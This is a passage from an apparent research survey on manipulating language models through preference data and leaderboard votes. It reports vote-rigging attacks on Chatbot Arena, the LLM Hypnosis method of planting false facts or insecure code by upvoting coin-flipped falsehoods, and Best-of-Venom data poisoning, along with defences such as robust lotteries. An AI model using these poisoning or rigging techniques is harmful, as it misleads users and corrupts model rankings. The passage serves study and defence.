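The conflict disappears when each query has only two options. NLHF without a penalty then returns the option the majority prefers. If annotators are decisive and the model's answer to one query doesn't constrain its answers to others, NLHF amounts to a separate majority vote on each query, so it is strategyproof under Wojtowicz and colleagues' assumptions about utilities. With more than two options, NLHF without a penalty has only the partial protection against misreporting that maximal lotteries provide,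 which is strongest when one answer beats every other by a wide margin.

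## What has been measured about steering through preference data

Strategyproofness concerns annotators who misstate their preferences. But people can also steer a model with honest labels, and preference data can be flawed even when nobody is trying to steer the model. Empirical studies tend to group these cases under names such as "noise" or "poisoning", although the voting theorems apply to them very differently.

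### Honest, strategic, hostile and careless annotators

| | What the annotators want | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrepresentative annotators** | A model that suits them | Their true preferences |
| **Strategic misreporting** | A model that suits them | False preferences |
| **Sabotage** | A model that misleads or harms others | Whatever rewards the harmful answers |
| **Careless labelling** | To get the task over with | Something close to a coin toss |

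The impossibility theorems and the guarantees against manipulation concern voters who strategically misreport their preferences. They assume a fixed set of voters, so they don't protect against an interest group that recruits annotators who already share its views. Even under random dictatorship, which nobody can manipulate by lying, the recruits' favourite wins with a probability equal to their share of the voters.

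By one theorem, maximal lotteries never give voters who share a ranking a reason, in the PC sense, to stay away. This favours recruiters, because bringing in supporters doesn't carry the risk that lying does. In the 100-voter example, the ten voters who lied got their favourite, z, with probability only 5/11. If an organiser instead brings in 11 new voters who truly rank z, x, w, then z beats x by 56 to 55 and w by 62 to 49, so z wins with certainty. If only nine turn up, x still wins, as it would have without them.

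A saboteur who wants a model to give false answers and labels them as better is reporting her preference accurately, so a strategyproof rule counts her label like any other. Voting theory does not settle whether such a preference should count.

Careless labels do less damage, at least in theory. If a share c of the labels on every pair are coin tosses, every expected margin shrinks to 1 − c times its size. A maximal lottery depends only on the relative sizes of the margins, so with enough labels it stays the same, and so does the Borda ranking. But carelessness makes the other three problems worse. If half of the labels are random, a ten-point lead becomes a five-point lead, and a coalition needs only half as many members to overturn it.

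### Votes on public leaderboards

Most measurements concern Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, much as RLHF fits rewards to labels. An attacker who wants to promote a model first has to recognise its answers.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that a simple classifier can tell a target model's answers from those of other models with over 95% accuracy. The study also adds simulated rigged votes to about 1.7 million real ones. The next table gives some of the results for the top five models at the time.

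| Move | Rigged votes | Prompts the attacker has to enter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, from fourth to fifth | 163 | 10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, from second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o, from third to fourth | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The 3,127 votes in the last row are less than 0.2% of all votes, but equal to 6.6% of the number Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received. The attacker also needs far more prompts than votes, because the target model seldom appears.

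Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, avoid this waste by rigging every vote, including those between two models other than the target. Bradley–Terry scores depend on all the votes together, so an attacker can help the target by voting against the models just above it. In simulations on the same data, 20,000 rigged votes, about 1.2% of the total, raised a model by ten places on average. Rigging only the target's own comparisons raised it by four. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess which models had written the answers, the average gain was three to five places.

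A maximal lottery would be less exposed to the second kind of attack, because as long as one model beats every other by majority, votes on pairs that don't include it don't change the result.

Rankings can be fragile even if every vote is honest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models are at the top. This is a worst case, because the removed votes are the ones that matter most, and it mainly shows how narrow the leads were. The study finds similar fragility on leaderboards for vision, web design and search. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), all three tested models moved by more than four places when 10% of votes were adversarial.

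All these attacks took place offline, without the site's defences. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and rate limits, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Another defence flags users whose votes differ from the usual pattern, but an attacker can evade it by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target model is absent. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* also acknowledges that a well-funded adversary could hire many people to cast legitimate votes, which no detector would catch.

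### How the result depends on who votes

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this sensitivity for maximal lotteries and illustrates it with three models and two groups of users. Within each group, every majority is 80 to 20. Majorities of English-speaking users prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Majorities of Spanish-speaking users prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. The formula for cycles gives the maximal lottery for any mix of the two groups.

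| English-speaking share | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 40% | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% |
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Between 51% and 49%, the majority preference between models 1 and 3 reverses, and model 3's chance of being chosen rises from zero to almost 50%. An organisation that wants model 3 can therefore gain a lot by recruiting a few more Spanish speakers, without anyone misreporting their preferences.

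The other users lose little, though. Suppose recruits supply a share ρ of the votes on every pair. In the combined votes, the lottery has an expected margin of at least zero over each model, and the recruits contribute at most ρ to this. Its margin among the other users is therefore at least −ρ/(1 − ρ) over any model. If the recruits supply 10% of the votes, the lottery wins at least 44% of its comparisons with any model among the other users. The same bound holds if the 10% are liars or saboteurs. The bound limits how unpopular the result can be on average, but a particular group of users may fare much worse. It also doesn't limit which model an interest group can get chosen.

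### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues propose a rule that protects such groups. The rule finds each lottery's lowest expected margin over any model, under any mix of groups that the designer considers plausible. A *robust lottery* is one that makes this margin as high as possible. The designer sets a radius, which limits how far the mix may stray from the observed one. At a radius of 0, the rule returns an ordinary maximal lottery. At a radius of 1, it allows every mix, including one with only a single group.

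In the example with three models, the robust lottery at radius 1 returns model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. In either group, this lottery wins at least 40% of comparisons with any model. Model 1 alone would win only 20% of comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers. The lottery includes model 2 as a hedge because model 2 beats model 3 in both groups.

The main test used 37,109 LMArena votes on 23 models, cast between April and July 2025. LMArena records nothing about its voters, so Khalaf and colleagues grouped the votes by the language of the prompt, which was English for 71%, Polish for 13%, Russian for 10% and Chinese for 7%. The maximal lottery for the pooled votes put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their main comparison, the robust lottery at radius 1 spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus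 4.

Khalaf and colleagues found that, on votes held back for testing, a larger radius raised the win rate in the worst-off group and modestly lowered it in the best-off groups. They show the gains only in graphs, so the exact size is hard to state. No lottery can guarantee a win rate above 50%, since a model ties with itself. Win rates also became more stable, as the gap between the votes used to compute the lottery and the held-back votes fell from about 6 percentage points to about 2. They found similar patterns in HUMAINE, a data set that records annotators' ethnic group.

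The extent of disagreement between the groups is less certain, and chance probably accounts for part of what was measured. For the five most disputed pairs of models, the language groups of two randomly chosen voters had opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time. But these are the extremes among 253 pairs, and some are based on very few votes. For example, English-language voters preferred a version of Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in 54 comparisons, while the opposite majority among Chinese-language voters came from only five.

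At radius 1, the number of votes from each group has no effect on the robust lottery, so an organiser gains nothing by recruiting more typical English-language voters. But the rule gives small groups a great deal of influence. There are about ten Chinese-language votes per pair of models, compared with about 103 English-language votes. Anyone who can write a prompt in Chinese can join that group, and about a dozen new votes would outweigh all the existing Chinese-language votes on a typical pair. Robust lotteries therefore work best if the designer can verify who belongs to which group.

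As a compromise, a designer can use a smaller radius. Khalaf and colleagues derive one that allows for chance variation in who votes, and their formula gives about 0.024 for the LMArena data at 95% confidence. The formula assumes that voters arrive at random, which is not true of recruited voters. A designer who worries about recruitment therefore has to guess how much of it there might be.

The robust lottery lacks some properties of maximal lotteries. In the three-model example, it returns model 1 with probability only 2/3 even if English speakers are a majority and model 1 is the Condorcet winner of the pooled votes. It also violates population-consistency. However, a developer still cannot change the probabilities of rival models by entering slightly weaker copies of its own model. On leaderboards that use average win rates, a variant of Borda, such copies can raise the original's rank.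 With a single group, the robust lottery is a maximal lottery, so it cannot be strategyproof in general.

### User feedback that changes a model

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied feedback that developers use for training, such as upvotes and downvotes from ordinary users, rather than leaderboards, which rank finished models. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, mostly with KTO, which learns from single upvotes and downvotes, and confirmed that the attack also works with DPO.

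The first experiment put 200 examples that rewarded a falsehood, such as a claim about a fictional animal called a "wag", into a training set of 2,000. The model then chose the false answer on 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it on 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem.

Ordinary users cannot write training examples, because the model writes the answers. Hillel and colleagues got around this by asking the model to toss a coin to decide whether to state a truth or a falsehood, then upvoting the falsehood. They report that a few hundred such interactions can plant false facts, fake financial news or a tendency to write insecure code. These were laboratory tests on small models, and a company that screens its feedback might discard such prompts.

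The 10% share in this experiment is somewhat misleading, because nobody else was asking about wags and so the attacker supplied all the labels on that subject. A voting rule can't defend against this, since every sensible rule returns an answer that all voters prefer. Hillel and colleagues also cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, collecting more feedback on other subjects gives little protection.

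*Best-of-Venom* (2024) altered preference data to make a model speak well of chosen targets. After three rounds of training on the answers that a reward model scored highest, the model spoke well of the target on at least 95% of test prompts. This held for every target on one data set and for four of six on another. Making the model speak badly of the targets was harder.

### Wrong labels in preference data

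*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measures how random label errors affect reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. Between 0% and 50% of the labels were swapped before training. For DeBERTa, a small model, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the rewards for the better and the worse answer. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, it took 32.6%. Accuracy in predicting people's choices did not fall at the same rate, so a developer who watches only accuracy could miss much of the damage.

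The errors were also less neutral than the theory suggests. Labels contain no information when half of them are swapped at random, yet the reward model trained on them tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. Careless annotators can therefore steer a model towards long answers that nobody asked for.

Error rates of this size may already be common. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model used to check human labels disagreed with 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of summary comparisons. DPO training worked better with the disputed labels reversed, which suggests that many were mistakes. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in UltraFeedback, another widely used data set.

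But a label that conflicts with a model's prediction is only weak evidence that the labeler was careless. Honest labels from a minority will also conflict with the predictions of a model that has learned the majority's preferences, and reversing those labels counts the minority's votes for the majority.

Filters for careless annotators have the same difficulty. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. They drop the labels of users who pick the stronger model's answer only about half the time, because those users are probably clicking at random. This would also drop an attentive user who likes the weaker model's style. A coalition that lies about a single subject would probably pass, because its members prefer the stronger model on everything else. The filter could therefore leave a less representative group of annotators,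 in which the coalition has a larger share.

### Gaps in the evidence

The training experiments all use RLHF or a related method such as DPO or KTO, and none trains a language model with NLHF on altered labels. Kim and colleagues included NLHF in their simulations of misreporting, but only for choosing films. Khalaf and colleagues apply maximal lotteries to real votes about language models, but only to select among finished models, and they don't falsify any votes.

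Each experiment also tests only the attacks its designers thought of, so a cleverer attack might do more harm. An and Du describe this problem in auctions designed by machine learning. Developers check such an auction by having a computer search for profitable false bids, and a weak search makes the auction look safer than it is.

None of these studies documents an organised group that steered a language model through preference data. Chatbot Arena's developers said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate their leaderboard, though votes from recruited supporters would be hard to recognise. The closest thing to a first-hand account comes from a Reddit moderator in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), who considers letting communities correct a model that detects hate speech and worries that some would mark everything they agreed with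 as harmless.
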